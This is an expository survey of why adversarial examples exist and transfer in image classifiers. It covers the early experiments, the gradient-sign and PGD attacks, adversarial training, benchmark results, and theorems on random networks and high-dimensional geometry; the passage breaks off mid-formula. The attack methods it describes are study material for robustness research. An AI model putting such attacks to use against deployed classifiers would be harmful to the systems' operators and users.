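# Why adversarial examples exist and transfer, and why networks merge different classes

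## What has to be explained

An adversarial example is an input deliberately altered so that a machine-learning model misclassifies it, while its true class stays the same. Researchers have studied the effect most closely in neural networks that classify images. A change to the pixels too faint for a person to notice can turn such a network's right answer into a wrong one. The altered image often fools other networks too, which is called transfer. Networks also make the opposite error of giving the same answer, and sometimes the same internal values on the way to it, to inputs that people place in different classes.

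Three things need explaining: why such small changes flip a network's output, why the same changes fool networks trained separately, and why inputs of different classes receive the same output. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reported both the flips and the transfer in deep networks in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*. Researchers have since proposed many explanations, but Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) still called the reasons mysterious in *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*.

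### Classifiers, norms and budgets

An image classifier is a function from pixel values to class scores. CIFAR-10, for example, is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes such as cat, ship and airplane. Each picture has 32 by 32 pixels with three colour values per pixel, so the network's input x is a list of 3,072 numbers, each scaled between 0 and 1. The network computes ten scores, and its answer f(x) is the class with the highest score. Every possible picture is a point in a space of 3,072 dimensions, which the classifier divides into regions, one for each class. The decision boundary is the set of points where the answer switches from one class to another. An adversarial example is a point close to a natural picture but on the wrong side of that boundary.

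How close two images are depends on how we measure δ, the list of changes to the pixel values. The L2 norm of δ is ordinary distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes, while the L-infinity norm is the largest change to any single value. The two norms can rank changes in opposite orders. Changing one colour value from 0 to 1 gives a norm of 1 on both measures, while changing all 3,072 values by 8/255 gives an L2 norm of about 1.74 and an L-infinity norm of about 0.031.

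The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest norm an attack's perturbation may have. On CIFAR-10 the usual budget is 8/255 in the L-infinity norm, so an attack may change each color value of a pixel by at most eight of the 255 steps between darkest and brightest. An untargeted attack succeeds if the model predicts any wrong class, and a targeted attack succeeds only if the model predicts a particular wrong class chosen in advance.

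### The experiments of 2013

Szegedy and colleagues posed the search as a targeted attack with no fixed budget. Given a picture x and a wrong label l, they wanted the change r with the smallest L2 norm for which f(x + r) = l and every pixel value stayed between 0 and 1. Nobody can solve that exactly for a typical neural network, so they minimised a substitute:

c · |r| + loss(x + r, l)

The loss is low when the network gives label l a high probability, and the constant c sets how much weight the size of the change gets relative to the loss. They tried different values of c, running L-BFGS, a standard gradient-based optimisation method, for each one, to find the smallest change that still produced the label. The result is approximate, so a smaller successful change may exist.

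The search succeeded on every sample tested. It worked on small networks for MNIST handwritten digits, on the photograph classifier AlexNet, and on QuocNet, a network of about a billion parameters that had learned from YouTube images without labels. AlexNet labeled every altered photograph in the paper's illustrations "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 AlexNet examples was 0.0065. If that is the root-mean-square change per pixel value, the measure the paper uses for its digit experiments, it is less than two of the 255 brightness steps.

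Random noise of similar size causes almost no errors. For a digit network with two hidden layers of 100 units, tailored changes averaging 0.058 per pixel produced an error on every training digit. Gaussian noise of 0.1, nearly twice as large, produced no errors, and noise of 0.3 produced errors on 5% of digits. The direction of the change evidently matters far more than its size.

Szegedy and colleagues then fed the digits altered for one network to five others. Digits altered for a network with 200-unit layers caused 20.3% errors in the 100-unit network, whereas digits altered for the 100-unit network caused 6.6% errors in the 200-unit one. Some of the high error rates in their results are not due to transfer. A heavily regularised linear classifier misclassified 21% to 25% of the digits altered for models with hidden layers, but it already misclassified 21.2% of the unaltered ones.

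To test whether the effect depended on shared training data, the researchers split the 60,000 MNIST training images into two halves. They trained a source network on one half. They also trained two target networks, one with a different architecture on the same half and one with the source's architecture on the other half. The table gives the target networks' errors on test digits altered to fool the source.

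| Change to the test digits (size per pixel) | Different architecture, same half | Same architecture, other half |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 2.1% |
| Gaussian noise (0.1) | 2.8% | 2.7% |
| Smallest successful attack on the source (0.062) | 26.2% | 5.9% |
| The same attack, enlarged (0.1) | 98% | 43% |

At its smallest size, the attack barely transfers to the network trained on different data. When enlarged along the same direction, it causes sixteen times as many errors on that network as noise of equal size. This suggests that the two networks share vulnerable directions but place their boundaries at somewhat different distances, so a change that just crosses one boundary does not reach the other. The networks were small and the images simple. The counts include any error, so they measure only untargeted transfer. The result still matters in practice. *A Survey on Transferability of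 Adversarial Examples across Deep Neural Networks* (2023) explains that much of the interest in transfer comes from black-box attacks, in which an attacker who cannot inspect the target builds the attack on a different model.

Szegedy and colleagues offered a first guess at the cause. They suggested that adversarial inputs might form pockets of such low probability that a test set almost never contains one. The pockets might still be so dense that one lies near virtually every test image, much as the rational numbers are scattered among the reals. This would explain how a network can have high test accuracy even though attacks on it always succeed. The analogy can't be exact, because a network's scores vary continuously with its input. If the network gives a point the wrong class by a clear margin, it gives the same wrong class to every point in a small ball around it, and the rational numbers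 contain no such balls. The guess also doesn't explain why two networks would have their pockets in the same places.

They also calculated upper bounds on how much each layer can amplify a small change. For AlexNet's eight main layers, the bounds range from 2.75 to 11 and multiply to roughly 790,000, excluding normalisation layers. A bound this large allows for great instability but does not prove that any exists, and they acknowledge that it does not explain transfer.

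### Projected gradient descent and adversarial training

Later work mostly fixes the budget and looks for the worst change inside it. The usual tool is projected gradient descent (PGD), which Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, put at the centre of both attack and defence. The attack starts from a random point within the budget and repeats one update:

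xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign( ∇ₓ L(θ, xᵗ, y) ) )

Here L is the loss of a network with parameters θ on the correct label y. The gradient ∇ₓL gives, for each pixel value, how the loss would change if that value rose slightly. Each step moves every value by α in the direction that raises the loss. The projection Π then brings any value more than ε from its original back within that range. A targeted version instead lowers the loss on the chosen wrong label. A single step of size ε from the original picture is the fast gradient sign method. *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples* (2014) introduced this method and proposed that tiny changes add up because networks behave almost linearly.

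Mądry and colleagues' experiments with PGD are relevant to the guess about rare pockets. They started PGD from 100,000 random points around each of five images. The end points had very similar losses, and in their wider experiments such points were about as far apart as random points within the perturbation budget. So the damaging inputs around an ordinary image are plentiful and spread out. Random sampling misses them because they take up little of the volume, but a search that follows the gradient finds them from almost anywhere.

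The same search yields a defence. Adversarial training means training on attacked inputs with their correct labels, and Mądry and colleagues wrote it as a problem with two nested parts:

minimise over θ the average of [ max over ‖δ‖ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ]

The inner maximum is the attack, which PGD approximates for each training picture, and the outer minimum is ordinary training on the attacked pictures. Szegedy and colleagues had already mixed adversarial examples into training, mainly to improve accuracy on normal digits. By 2017 the aim was security, and Mądry and colleagues' best CIFAR-10 network was still 46% accurate under their strongest attacks. They took this as a sign that secure networks were within reach.

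### Where robustness stands

Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a model classifies correctly under the strongest attacks tried within the budget. Salvatore and colleagues point out that it can be too high but not too low, because a better attack may be found later. To make scores comparable, Croce and Hein proposed AutoAttack in *Reliable evaluation of adversarial robustness with an ensemble of diverse parameter-free attacks* (2020). It combines two refined versions of PGD with two attacks of other kinds, has no settings to tune, and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four attacks fail.

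The public leaderboard RobustBench tests networks with AutoAttack and records any stronger attack that lowers a score. In its CIFAR-10 list, at a budget of 8/255, a network with standard training has 94.78% accuracy on clean images and 0% robust accuracy. The 2017 method reaches 44.04% robust accuracy. The top-ranked network, from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), was adversarially trained using 300 million synthetic images and has 73.71% robust and 93.68% clean accuracy. *Sensitivity as a Double-Edged Sword* (June 2026) still ranked it first.

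Some reported figures are higher, but they need careful interpretation. MeanSparse, a modification of that network, scores 75.28% under AutoAttack, so *VanillaBench* (Bunzel, 2026) names it the most robust model. An attack adapted to the modification lowers its score to 73.10%. Another defence on the list dropped from 71.28% to 64.20% when testers added attacks transferred from the network it was based on. In September, *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification* (2026) claimed 76.63% for a randomised network without adversarial training, but it used a variant of AutoAttack for randomised models, so this figure is not directly comparable with the leaderboard's.

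Progress falls off quickly as tasks get harder. The best robust accuracy that RobustBench lists for CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 classes, is 42.66%. Making networks robust also lowers their accuracy on unaltered images. Across 96 robust CIFAR-10 models, Bunzel found that this accuracy was on average 7.6 points lower than that of undefended networks with the same or a related architecture.

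More computing power will probably not close the gap. Bartoldson and colleagues fitted curves to the results of many training runs and predicted that robust accuracy would level off near 90%, at about 10³⁰ operations. They then showed the 2,629 attacked test images that their best network got wrong to three members of the team and to the language model GPT-4. By the team's criteria, 727 of the images no longer fitted their original label. Some had become unrecognisable. In 39% of the 727, the network and most of the people agreed on the same wrong class. The sample of judges is tiny, but the result suggests that a perturbation budget of 8/255 does not always preserve the true class, as robustness measurements assume it does.

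### Sensitivity errors and invariance errors

If changing an input can also change its true class, a model can make two kinds of error. A sensitivity error occurs when the model's answer changes but the true class does not, as when AlexNet labels a photograph of something else "ostrich" after a faint alteration. An invariance error occurs when the true class changes but the model's answer does not. *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations* (Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues, 2020) gives an example in which changing 20 pixels turns a handwritten 3 into a 5 for any human reader, but overly invariant models still label it 3.

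Robust accuracy counts sensitivity errors but not invariance errors. If an attack turns a 3 into a 5 within the budget, the benchmark still counts "3" as the correct answer. Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues (2018) found in *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* that they could alter the class-specific content of almost any image without changing even a network's hidden activations, so a theory of the decision boundary alone may not be enough.

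### What an explanation has to account for

The first thing to explain is how small adversarial perturbations can be. For a standard network, errors lie within 8/255 of essentially every CIFAR-10 test image, while much larger random noise can leave a network's answers unchanged. This is harder to explain than why an imperfect classifier has errors somewhere.

A second constraint on any explanation is how the perturbations look. Those that fool standard networks resemble faint noise, with no visible trace of the class the network predicts. Some of those that fool the adversarially trained network of Bartoldson and colleagues form a recognisable picture of the wrong class. An account that implies perturbations must look like noise has to explain why adversarial training changes their appearance.

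Because adversarial examples transfer between networks, they cannot be explained by accidental flaws unique to each network. But transfer is partial and uneven. It is stronger from the 200-unit digit network to the 100-unit one than in the other direction, and weaker between networks trained on different data than between networks with different architectures. A theory that all networks learn the same thing would therefore predict more transfer than occurs.

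Most explanations of adversarial examples leave out merging. A decision boundary that runs too close to natural images explains why small changes flip the network's label. It doesn't explain why a 3 and a 5 would fall on the same side of that boundary, or why two pictures of different things would produce identical activations inside the network.

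## How tiny changes add up in a linear classifier

Digital photographs usually store each colour value in 8 bits, so saving a picture erases any difference smaller than 1/255 of the brightness range. A classifier should therefore treat two pictures the same when every value differs by less than that. In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy started from this point and argued that even a simple linear classifier can treat such pictures differently if its input has enough values. They proposed that deep networks are vulnerable because they are too close to linear, whereas earlier speculation had blamed their extreme nonlinearity.

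### The arithmetic

A linear classifier for two classes multiplies each input value by a weight, adds up the products to get a score, and picks a class by the score's sign. If x is the list of n input values and w is the list of weights, the score is w·x, leaving aside a constant. Adding a perturbation δ to the input changes the score by w·δ, whatever the value of x.

Suppose an attacker may change each value by at most ε and wants to raise the score as far as possible. The best choice is to add ε wherever the weight is positive and subtract ε wherever it is negative, which is δ = ε · sign(w). Every term of the sum is then positive, and the shift is

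w·δ = ε(|w₁| + |w₂| + … + |wₙ|) = εmn

where m is the mean absolute weight. The L-infinity norm of the perturbation is still ε however many inputs there are, but the shift grows in proportion to n.

A CIFAR-10 picture has n = 3,072 values. With m = 0.01 and the usual budget of ε = 8/255, changing each value shifts the score by about 0.0003, and all the changes together shift it by about 0.96. If the changes stay the same size but their signs are random, most of the contributions cancel. When all the weights have the same absolute size, the typical shift is then εm√n, or about 0.017, so the aligned change is √3,072 ≈ 55 times as effective. If the weights follow a bell curve instead, the factor is about 44. This is why random noise did so little harm in the digit experiments of 2013.

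Goodfellow and colleagues compared the effect to accidental steganography, where steganography means hiding a message inside an ordinary picture. A linear model responds only to the part of its input that lines up with its weights, even if the rest of the input is far stronger.

### Which linear classifiers are fragile

Whether a shift of 0.96 flips the answer depends on the size of the original score, which the formula εmn doesn't include. If the pixel values have a root-mean-square of 0.5 and the weights are ±0.01 with signs unrelated to the picture, the terms in the score mostly cancel, and its typical size is 0.01 × 0.5 × √3,072 ≈ 0.28. An aligned change of about 0.009 per value, a little over two of the 255 brightness steps, is enough to flip a score of that size.

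Another classifier separates dark pictures, with every value near 0.25, from bright ones, with every value near 0.75. All its weights are 0.01, and its boundary is at medium brightness. A bright picture scores 0.01 × 0.25 × 3,072 = 7.68 above the boundary, so a shift of 0.96 is far too small to change its class. The attacker would need to lower every value by 0.25, or 64 brightness steps, which turns the picture grey. Adding more pixels doesn't help the attacker here, because the margin and the shift both grow in proportion to n.

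A linear classifier with high-dimensional input is fragile only if its weights also respond more strongly to some faint pattern than to the visible difference between the classes. *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) makes this objection to the linear account, calling its formal argument unconvincing and defining classes of images on which linear models do not suffer from adversarial examples. It also connects fragility to regularisation, a penalty on large weights during training. The classifier is least fragile under very strong regularisation, when it comes close to assigning each picture to the class with the nearer average picture. When regularisation is very weak, the boundary tilts to fit the training data, and strong adversarial examples appear.

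Ordinary training can produce fragile linear classifiers. Goodfellow and colleagues trained logistic regression, a linear method, to tell 3s from 7s in the MNIST set of handwritten digits. It misclassified 1.6% of the unaltered digits and 99% of those altered with ε = 0.25. To a human eye, the perturbation was not obviously related to the difference between a 3 and a 7. The change was large, at eight times the usual CIFAR-10 budget, but they argued that people can still read the altered digits easily because MNIST pixels are essentially either ink or blank. Even so, the boundary-tilting paper found these digits qualitatively very different from the adversarial photographs that fool deep networks.

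### The gradient-sign attack

Close to any particular picture, the gradient of a deep network gives a linear approximation to it, even though the whole network is nonlinear. Goodfellow and colleagues expected this approximation to hold over a useful distance because engineers favour nearly linear components, which are easier to train. The common ReLU unit, for example, passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. If the network is close enough to linear, the gradient of the loss can replace w in δ = ε · sign(w), which gives the fast gradient sign method.

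The attack needs one gradient calculation, whereas the 2013 search needed a long optimisation for each picture. For logistic regression, no other perturbation within the budget increases the loss more, but for a network the attack relies on a linear approximation and works only as well as that approximation holds. The table gives the reported results. Softmax regression is a linear classifier for several classes, and each unit in a maxout network outputs the largest of several linear functions.

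| Classifier | Test images | ε | Error rate under attack | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST | 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST | 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10 | 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |
| RBF network | MNIST | 0.25 | 55.4% | 1.2% |

The CIFAR-10 figure can't be compared with today's benchmarks because the researchers had rescaled the images to a standard deviation of about 0.5. They also showed that GoogLeNet, a large image classifier, classified one photograph differently after a perturbation of 0.007, about the smallest step in an 8-bit image.

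The units of the RBF network, by contrast, respond to how close an input is to a stored point, so the network's confidence falls with distance instead of rising steadily in some direction. It still made many errors, but with almost no confidence. This fits the linear account, but the researchers could not turn it into a practical defence. Every model they built that was nonlinear enough in this way to resist the attack also had a high error rate on its own training data.

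They then moved one digit along the attack direction by varying ε. The maxout network's class scores rose and fell in nearly straight segments, and the wrong answers persisted over a wide range of ε. This is hard to reconcile with the 2013 guess that adversarial inputs lie in tiny scattered pockets.

A strongly curved function can also rise in the direction of its gradient, so the success of a single step is weaker evidence of near-linearity than it may seem. A better test is whether further steps help. They can't in a linear model, because the first step already has the largest effect the budget allows. Training on gradient-sign examples cut the maxout network's error rate on such attacks from 89.4% to 17.9%. But *A single gradient step finds adversarial examples on random two-layers neural networks* (Bubeck, Cherapanamjeri and colleagues, 2021) points out that later work found networks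 trained this way still fail against attacks with several steps. These networks must therefore curve appreciably within the budget. Since they remain vulnerable, near-linearity can't be a necessary cause of adversarial examples, though it may be a sufficient one.

### Similar weights as the cause of transfer

If only the direction of a change matters, we should expect some transfer between models. To transfer, a perturbation only needs to be long enough and have a positive dot product with the gradient of the other model's loss. This requirement is much looser than having to land in a particular small region of input space.

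The way tiny changes add up does not explain why different models often give an altered picture the same wrong label. To account for this, Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that networks trained by current methods all resemble the linear classifier that the same training set would produce. That classifier would have roughly the same weights if trained on different subsets of the data, because learning algorithms generalise. Separately trained networks would then be vulnerable to changes in the same directions, even if their architectures and training examples differed.

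To test the idea, they altered digits to fool a deep maxout network and gave them to softmax regression and an RBF network. On the digits that fooled the maxout network, softmax regression predicted the same wrong class 54.6% of the time and the RBF network 16.0%. Much of this gap comes from the two models' different error rates. On digits that softmax regression and the maxout network both got wrong, the two predicted the same class 84.6% of the time. On digits that the RBF and maxout networks both got wrong, the two agreed 54.3% of the time.

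The higher figure supports the hypothesis, but the lower one complicates it, because the supposedly nonlinear RBF network agrees far more often than the 11% or so expected if a model chose at random among the nine wrong digits. The researchers inferred that the RBF network has a strong linear component. Some digits may also look alike, so that a damaged 4 tends to become a 9 in any reasonable classifier. The experiment can't separate the two explanations, and the researchers granted that their hypothesis does not cover all the shared mistakes. *RobustBlack* (Djilani, Ghamizi and Cordy, 2024) counts linearity among ten main theories of transfer whose supporting experiments used incomplete test protocols.

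### Networks with random weights

In 2014 near-linearity was a hypothesis backed by experiments. Mathematicians have since proved a version of it for networks with random weights, as networks have before training. In *Most ReLU Networks Suffer from ℓ² Adversarial Perturbations*, Daniely and Schacham (2020) studied ReLU networks with d inputs, where each layer is much narrower than the one before and the sign of a single output gives the class. They showed that for any fixed nonzero input x with L2 norm ‖x‖, and weights drawn from a Gaussian distribution, following the gradient over a distance of order ‖x‖/√d, up to logarithmic factors, flips the sign of the output. The probability of this approaches 1 as d grows.

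The result holds for any distribution of inputs, even on tasks that some other classifier could solve robustly. Daniely and Schacham consider these the interesting cases, since people solve them without being fooled.

Their proof follows the gradient along a path. Bubeck and colleagues showed that for two-layer networks a single step is enough. They studied the function

f(x) = (1/√k) · Σ aⱼ ψ(wⱼ·x), summed over the k hidden units

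where each aⱼ is +1 or −1 at random, the entries of each wⱼ are Gaussian with variance 1/d, and ψ is the activation function, the nonlinear operation that each unit applies. They scaled the input so that ‖x‖ = √d, which makes a typical input value about 1. The argument for a smooth ψ then goes as follows.

- The output f(x) has a size of order 1. It is a sum of k terms with random signs, so it grows like √k, and the factor in front cancels that growth.
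- The gradient of f at x also has a length of order 1.
- The gradient barely changes nearby. The second derivatives, measured as the greatest curvature in any direction, are of order 1/√d up to logarithmic factors. Moving a distance r therefore changes the gradient by roughly r/√d at most, which is negligible while r is much smaller than √d.

Over such distances the function is effectively linear, and its slope and output are both of order 1. A step of constant length in the direction that pushes the output toward zero is therefore enough to change its sign. The input has length √d, so the step is shorter by a factor of order √d. A ReLU has no second derivative at its kink, so the proof for ReLU networks bounds the change in the gradient directly, using the fact that few units switch on or off during a short step.

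‖x‖/√d is the root-mean-square input value. If this is 0.5 for a CIFAR-10 picture, a perturbation of length 0.5 spread evenly over the 3,072 input values changes each by about 0.009. The figure is the same for the linear classifier with random weights, because the network behaves like one at this scale. The theorems leave constants unspecified, so the figure indicates only the order of magnitude.

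Bubeck and colleagues also tried the attack on simulated networks with random weights. In networks with one hidden layer and more than 50 inputs and 50 hidden units, a single gradient step flipped all 10,000 samples. The same happened in networks with up to six hidden layers once they were large enough.

Later theorems removed most of the restrictions. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri (2021), in *Adversarial Examples in Multi-Layer Random ReLU Networks*, extended the result to any fixed number of layers, as long as the narrowest is not extremely narrow compared with the widest. With probability at least 1 − p, one gradient step flips the sign, and its length relative to the input is at most

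c · √( log(1/p) / d )

where the constant c depends on the depth. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, removed the upper limits on width and allowed almost any activation function. They did not need the network to be nearly linear throughout a neighbourhood, only along the gradient. In February 2026, Daniely and Mehalel (2026), in *Most Convolutional Networks Suffer from Small Adversarial Perturbations*, reached the same distance for convolutional networks, the kind that usually handles images. Their proof requires smooth activations, constant depth and layers that do not widen too much. They also explain why the distance is essentially the smallest possible. A linear classifier with a random weight vector typically puts its boundary at a distance of about ‖x‖/√d from the input, so no attack on it can succeed with a much shorter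 step.

Bartlett and colleagues proved that if the number of layers grows as a suitable power of d, a random ReLU network computes a nearly constant function, so it has no adversarial examples.

### What changes with training

A network with random weights resembles the fragile linear classifier with random signs, because its weights bear no relation to the pictures. Training could in principle make it more like the safer classifier, which separates bright pictures from dark ones. Bartlett and colleagues left open whether trained networks keep the nearly linear behaviour.

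The evidence so far is thin. Daniely and Schacham trained networks of two to eight layers to tell even digits from odd ones, with every picture x scaled to length ‖x‖ = 28. For most of 1,000 digits, gradient descent found an adversarial example within a few units, close to the predicted order of ‖x‖/√d = 1. This supports the predicted distance but not the linear explanation, because the search could take many steps. Montanari and Wu cite a proof that trained two-layer ReLU networks are also fragile, but it assumes no more than about √d training examples, which is 55 pictures for CIFAR-10, whose training set has 50,000.

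The theorems also don't specify the sensitive directions beyond identifying them with the gradient. Montanari and Wu calculated that gradient for a random two-layer network and found a tiny component along the input and a much larger one in a random Gaussian direction. An attack on such a network therefore exploits a direction set mostly by the random draw of the weights. Redrawing the weights would give a new gradient nearly orthogonal to the old one, with a typical cosine of around 1/√d, or 0.018 for a CIFAR-10 picture. (The cosine is 1 for two vectors that point the same way and 0 for two at right angles.) The theorems explain why the perturbations can be so small, but not why they transfer. Any directions that networks share have to come from training. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, trace these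 shared directions to overlaps between the features that a network learns.

The 2014 hypothesis also attributes shared directions to training, and its claim about similar weights can be tested. The weights of two networks with different architectures don't correspond one to one, but their gradients with respect to the same picture can be compared, and in a linear model the gradient of the score is the weight vector. *Delving into Transferable Adversarial Examples and Black-box Attacks* (2016) compared these gradients for several large image classifiers and found that the cosine between them was close to 0 for every pair of different models. *Adversarial Attacks of Vision Tasks in the Past 10 Years*, a 2024 survey by Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, also reports that models trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, do not have similar weights. It suggests that the similarity may exist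 only for small datasets such as MNIST and CIFAR-10.

This is strong evidence against the idea that all networks approximate one shared linear classifier, but it does not quite rule out a linear explanation of transfer. If the target is nearly linear, a step of length r along the source's gradient changes the target's score by r times the length of the target's gradient times the cosine of the angle between the two gradients. With a cosine of 0.05, the attack would have to be twenty times as long as the shortest one that fools the target. A standard ImageNet input has about 150,000 values, and two random directions in that space have a typical cosine of 0.0026. A measured cosine can therefore be close to 0 but still many times larger than chance, so an enlarged attack can transfer even when the smallest one does not.

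## Two concentric spheres and the effects of high dimension

Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018) proposed in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, first titled *Adversarial Spheres*, that adversarial examples may depend little on the kind of function a network computes, which the linear account treats as their cause. If inputs fill a high-dimensional surface evenly and a classifier gets even a tiny share of them wrong, almost every input will lie close to an error. They tested this idea on an artificial task simple enough to analyse exactly.

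### The task and the networks

Each input is a point in 500-dimensional space. Half of the points lie at distance 1 from the origin and half at distance 1.3, spread evenly in all directions, so the two classes form concentric spheres. The network has to tell which sphere a point is on. Computing the point's length and comparing it with a threshold such as 1.15 classifies every point correctly. Since the true class depends only on length, an attacker can move a point along its sphere and be certain that its class stays the same, which isn't possible when altering a photograph.

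Gilmer and colleagues trained a ReLU network with two hidden layers and 1,000 hidden units on 50 million points, using each point once. It made no errors on 10 million new points from each sphere. They then searched for errors with a version of PGD that rescales the point to its original length after every step. Starting from random points on the inner sphere, the search found misclassified points at an average distance of 0.18, whereas the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. All these errors are on the data manifold, the set that contains the task's natural inputs, so leaving the manifold can't explain them.

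The effect depended on dimension. The search found no errors in networks trained the same way on fewer than 100 dimensions, and at 100 dimensions the average distance was about 0.7.

A simpler network makes it easier to see how a classifier can be so accurate and still so fragile. Its hidden units square their inputs, so after a suitable rotation of the coordinates it assigns a point z to the inner sphere when

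α₁z₁² + α₂z₂² + … + α₅₀₀z₅₀₀² < 1

This rule classifies every point correctly only if all 500 coefficients lie between 1/1.3² ≈ 0.59 and 1. After training on a million points, at least 325 coefficients were outside that range, yet the estimated error rate was at most about 10⁻¹¹. On the inner sphere each zᵢ² averages 1/500, so for a random point the sum is close to the average coefficient, and coefficients that are too high offset those that are too low. An attacker moves the point towards the directions with coefficients above 1 until the sum passes 1.

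With unlimited data, this network learned a perfect rule and had no adversarial examples. But when Gilmer and colleagues started it at a perfect solution and kept training, they found adversarial examples after 1,000 steps. Training lowers the average loss, which such rare errors barely affect. A similar classifier in 2,000 dimensions could ignore 62% of its input values and still have an estimated error rate of 10⁻¹⁴. Jacobsen and colleagues used the same spheres to study invariance errors.

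### Why a tiny error set lies close to most points

The explanation rests on an isoperimetric inequality, a theorem about which shape has the least boundary for its size. In the plane that shape is a circle, and on a sphere it is a cap, the part of the surface on one side of a flat cut. The argument for a sphere of radius 1 in d dimensions has four steps.

- Take any error set that covers a share μ of the sphere. Among all sets of that size, a cap has the greatest average distance from a random point. However a network's errors are arranged, they are on average at least as close as the cap would be.
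- The squares of a point's coordinates add up to 1, so each averages 1/d. A single coordinate therefore follows roughly a bell curve with standard deviation 1/√d. Almost every point lies close to the equator, whichever direction we call up.
- The cap has to hold a share μ of the points. It therefore begins at a height of z/√d, where z is the number of standard deviations beyond which a bell curve has a share μ left.
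- A typical point near the equator is then only about z/√d away from the cap.

For an error rate of 1%, z is 2.33, so in 500 dimensions the cap begins at a height of 0.104. In three dimensions, a cap covering 1% of the surface begins at 0.98 and is a small patch around the pole.

Reducing the error rate increases the average distance only slowly. To double the distance from 0.104 to 0.208, a classifier would have to cut its errors from one in 100 points to about one in 600,000. Even an error rate of one in ten million limits the average distance to 0.23, so the measured 0.18 is not far below the maximum for any classifier with that error rate.

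Gilmer and colleagues checked this with 60 networks, training three architectures on five amounts of data, four times each. Whenever a network made enough errors to estimate its error rate, the distance to the nearest error was close to the theoretical maximum. This held for the quadratic network and for an eight-layer network with 29 million parameters. So on this task the boundaries have no special defect, and the only way to increase the distance to the nearest error is to lower the error rate.

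The same arithmetic would be enough to explain why image classifiers are fragile if photographs were spread out like points on a sphere. In CIFAR-10's 3,072 dimensions, with an error rate of 5%, the average distance from an input to the nearest error would be at most 3% of the input's length. A change of 8/255 in every value is larger, at about 6% of the length of a picture whose values have a root-mean-square of 0.5.

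Real images follow this pattern less closely. For MNIST, Gilmer and colleagues built an artificial error set from the 1% of digits that lie furthest along the direction in which digits vary most. The average distance from a digit to this set was 6.59. For an ordinary convolutional network with 0.7% errors, the average distance was 1.3, far closer than its error rate required. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues made twice as many errors (1.4%), but their estimated distance was 5.0, almost four times as far. Error sets of the same size can lie at very different distances because most of the variation among the digits is along about 100 directions, whereas a sphere varies equally in all directions.

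### Theorems that cover every classifier

Several groups extended the argument beyond spheres in 2018. Mahloujifar, Diochnos and Mahmoody (2018), in *The Curse of Concentration in Robust Learning*, identified the property that makes it work, concentration of measure. A space has this property if any set that holds half of the probability is within a short distance of almost everything else. Let α(b) be the largest share of probability that can lie further than b from such a set.

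Suppose a classifier's error rate is greater than α(b₁). Then more than half of all inputs, by probability, lie within b₁ of an error. Otherwise, at least half would lie further than b₁ from every error, and the error rate could be at most α(b₁), which contradicts the assumption. Since the inputs within b₁ of an error make up more than half of the total, all but a share of at most α(b₂) of inputs lie within b₂ of one of them, and so within b₁ + b₂ of an error.

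When inputs are scaled to have a typical length around 1, α(b) shrinks at least as fast as k₁ · exp(−k₂b²d) on spheres, cubes and many other spaces, for some constants k₁ and k₂. The necessary distance is then of order 1/√d. The set of rotations is another such space, and *Existence of Adversarial Examples for Random Convolutional Networks via Isoperimetric Inequalities* (2025) uses it to prove that random convolutional ReLU networks of any constant depth have adversarial examples. The theorem of Mahloujifar and colleagues requires a classifier that makes some errors and a concentrated input distribution. They left open whether the distribution of photographs is concentrated.

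Shafahi, Huang and colleagues (2018), in *Are adversarial examples inevitable?*, dropped the need for errors and made an assumption about each class instead. They treated pictures as points in a cube with every value between 0 and 1, and assumed that the probability density of a class never exceeds some number U. A class spread evenly over the whole cube has U = 1. Take any classifier and a class to which it assigns at most half of the cube. A random picture from that class is either misclassified or within L2 distance ε of a point with a different label, with probability at least

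1 − U · exp(−2πε²) / (2πε)

For U = 1 and ε = 1, this is 99.97%. The cube of CIFAR-10 pictures has a diagonal of about 55, so a distance of 1, spread evenly over all values, changes each value by fewer than five of the 255 brightness steps.

But a class with U = 1 would consist of pure noise. Let ε be 1.74, the length of a change of 8/255 in every value. The formula then gives a positive probability only if U is below about 2 × 10⁹. A class can exceed this limit even if it covers almost the full range of each value, because density multiplies across dimensions. If a class is spread evenly over a box that covers 99.3% of each value's range, leaving out fewer than two brightness steps, U is (1/0.993)³⁰⁷², or about 2.4 × 10⁹, and the formula guarantees nothing at this distance. For the L-infinity norm with a maximum change of 8/255, the formula guarantees nothing even when U = 1.

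Shafahi and colleagues recognised that their result depends crucially on U. They considered enlarging each MNIST digit by replacing every pixel with a block of identical pixels, and proved that the smallest L2 change able to fool every classifier grows in proportion to the picture's length. Adding dimensions in this way therefore makes robust classification no harder. They also compared MNIST digits enlarged to 3,136 values with CIFAR-10 pictures, which have 3,072. The CIFAR-10 classifiers were far easier to fool, with or without adversarial training. Shafahi and colleagues attributed at least part of the difference to the greater variety of the photographs, and called the question in their title ill-posed.

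Fawzi, Fawzi and Fawzi (2018), in *Adversarial vulnerability for any classifier*, assumed that a smooth generator produces the images. It takes a list of k random Gaussian numbers, called the latent vector, and turns it into a picture. Moving the latent vector by a distance t changes the picture by at most Lt. If no class makes up more than half of the pictures, then for any classifier the probability that a change of length η or less alters its answer is at least

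1 − √(π/2) · exp(−(η/L)²/2)

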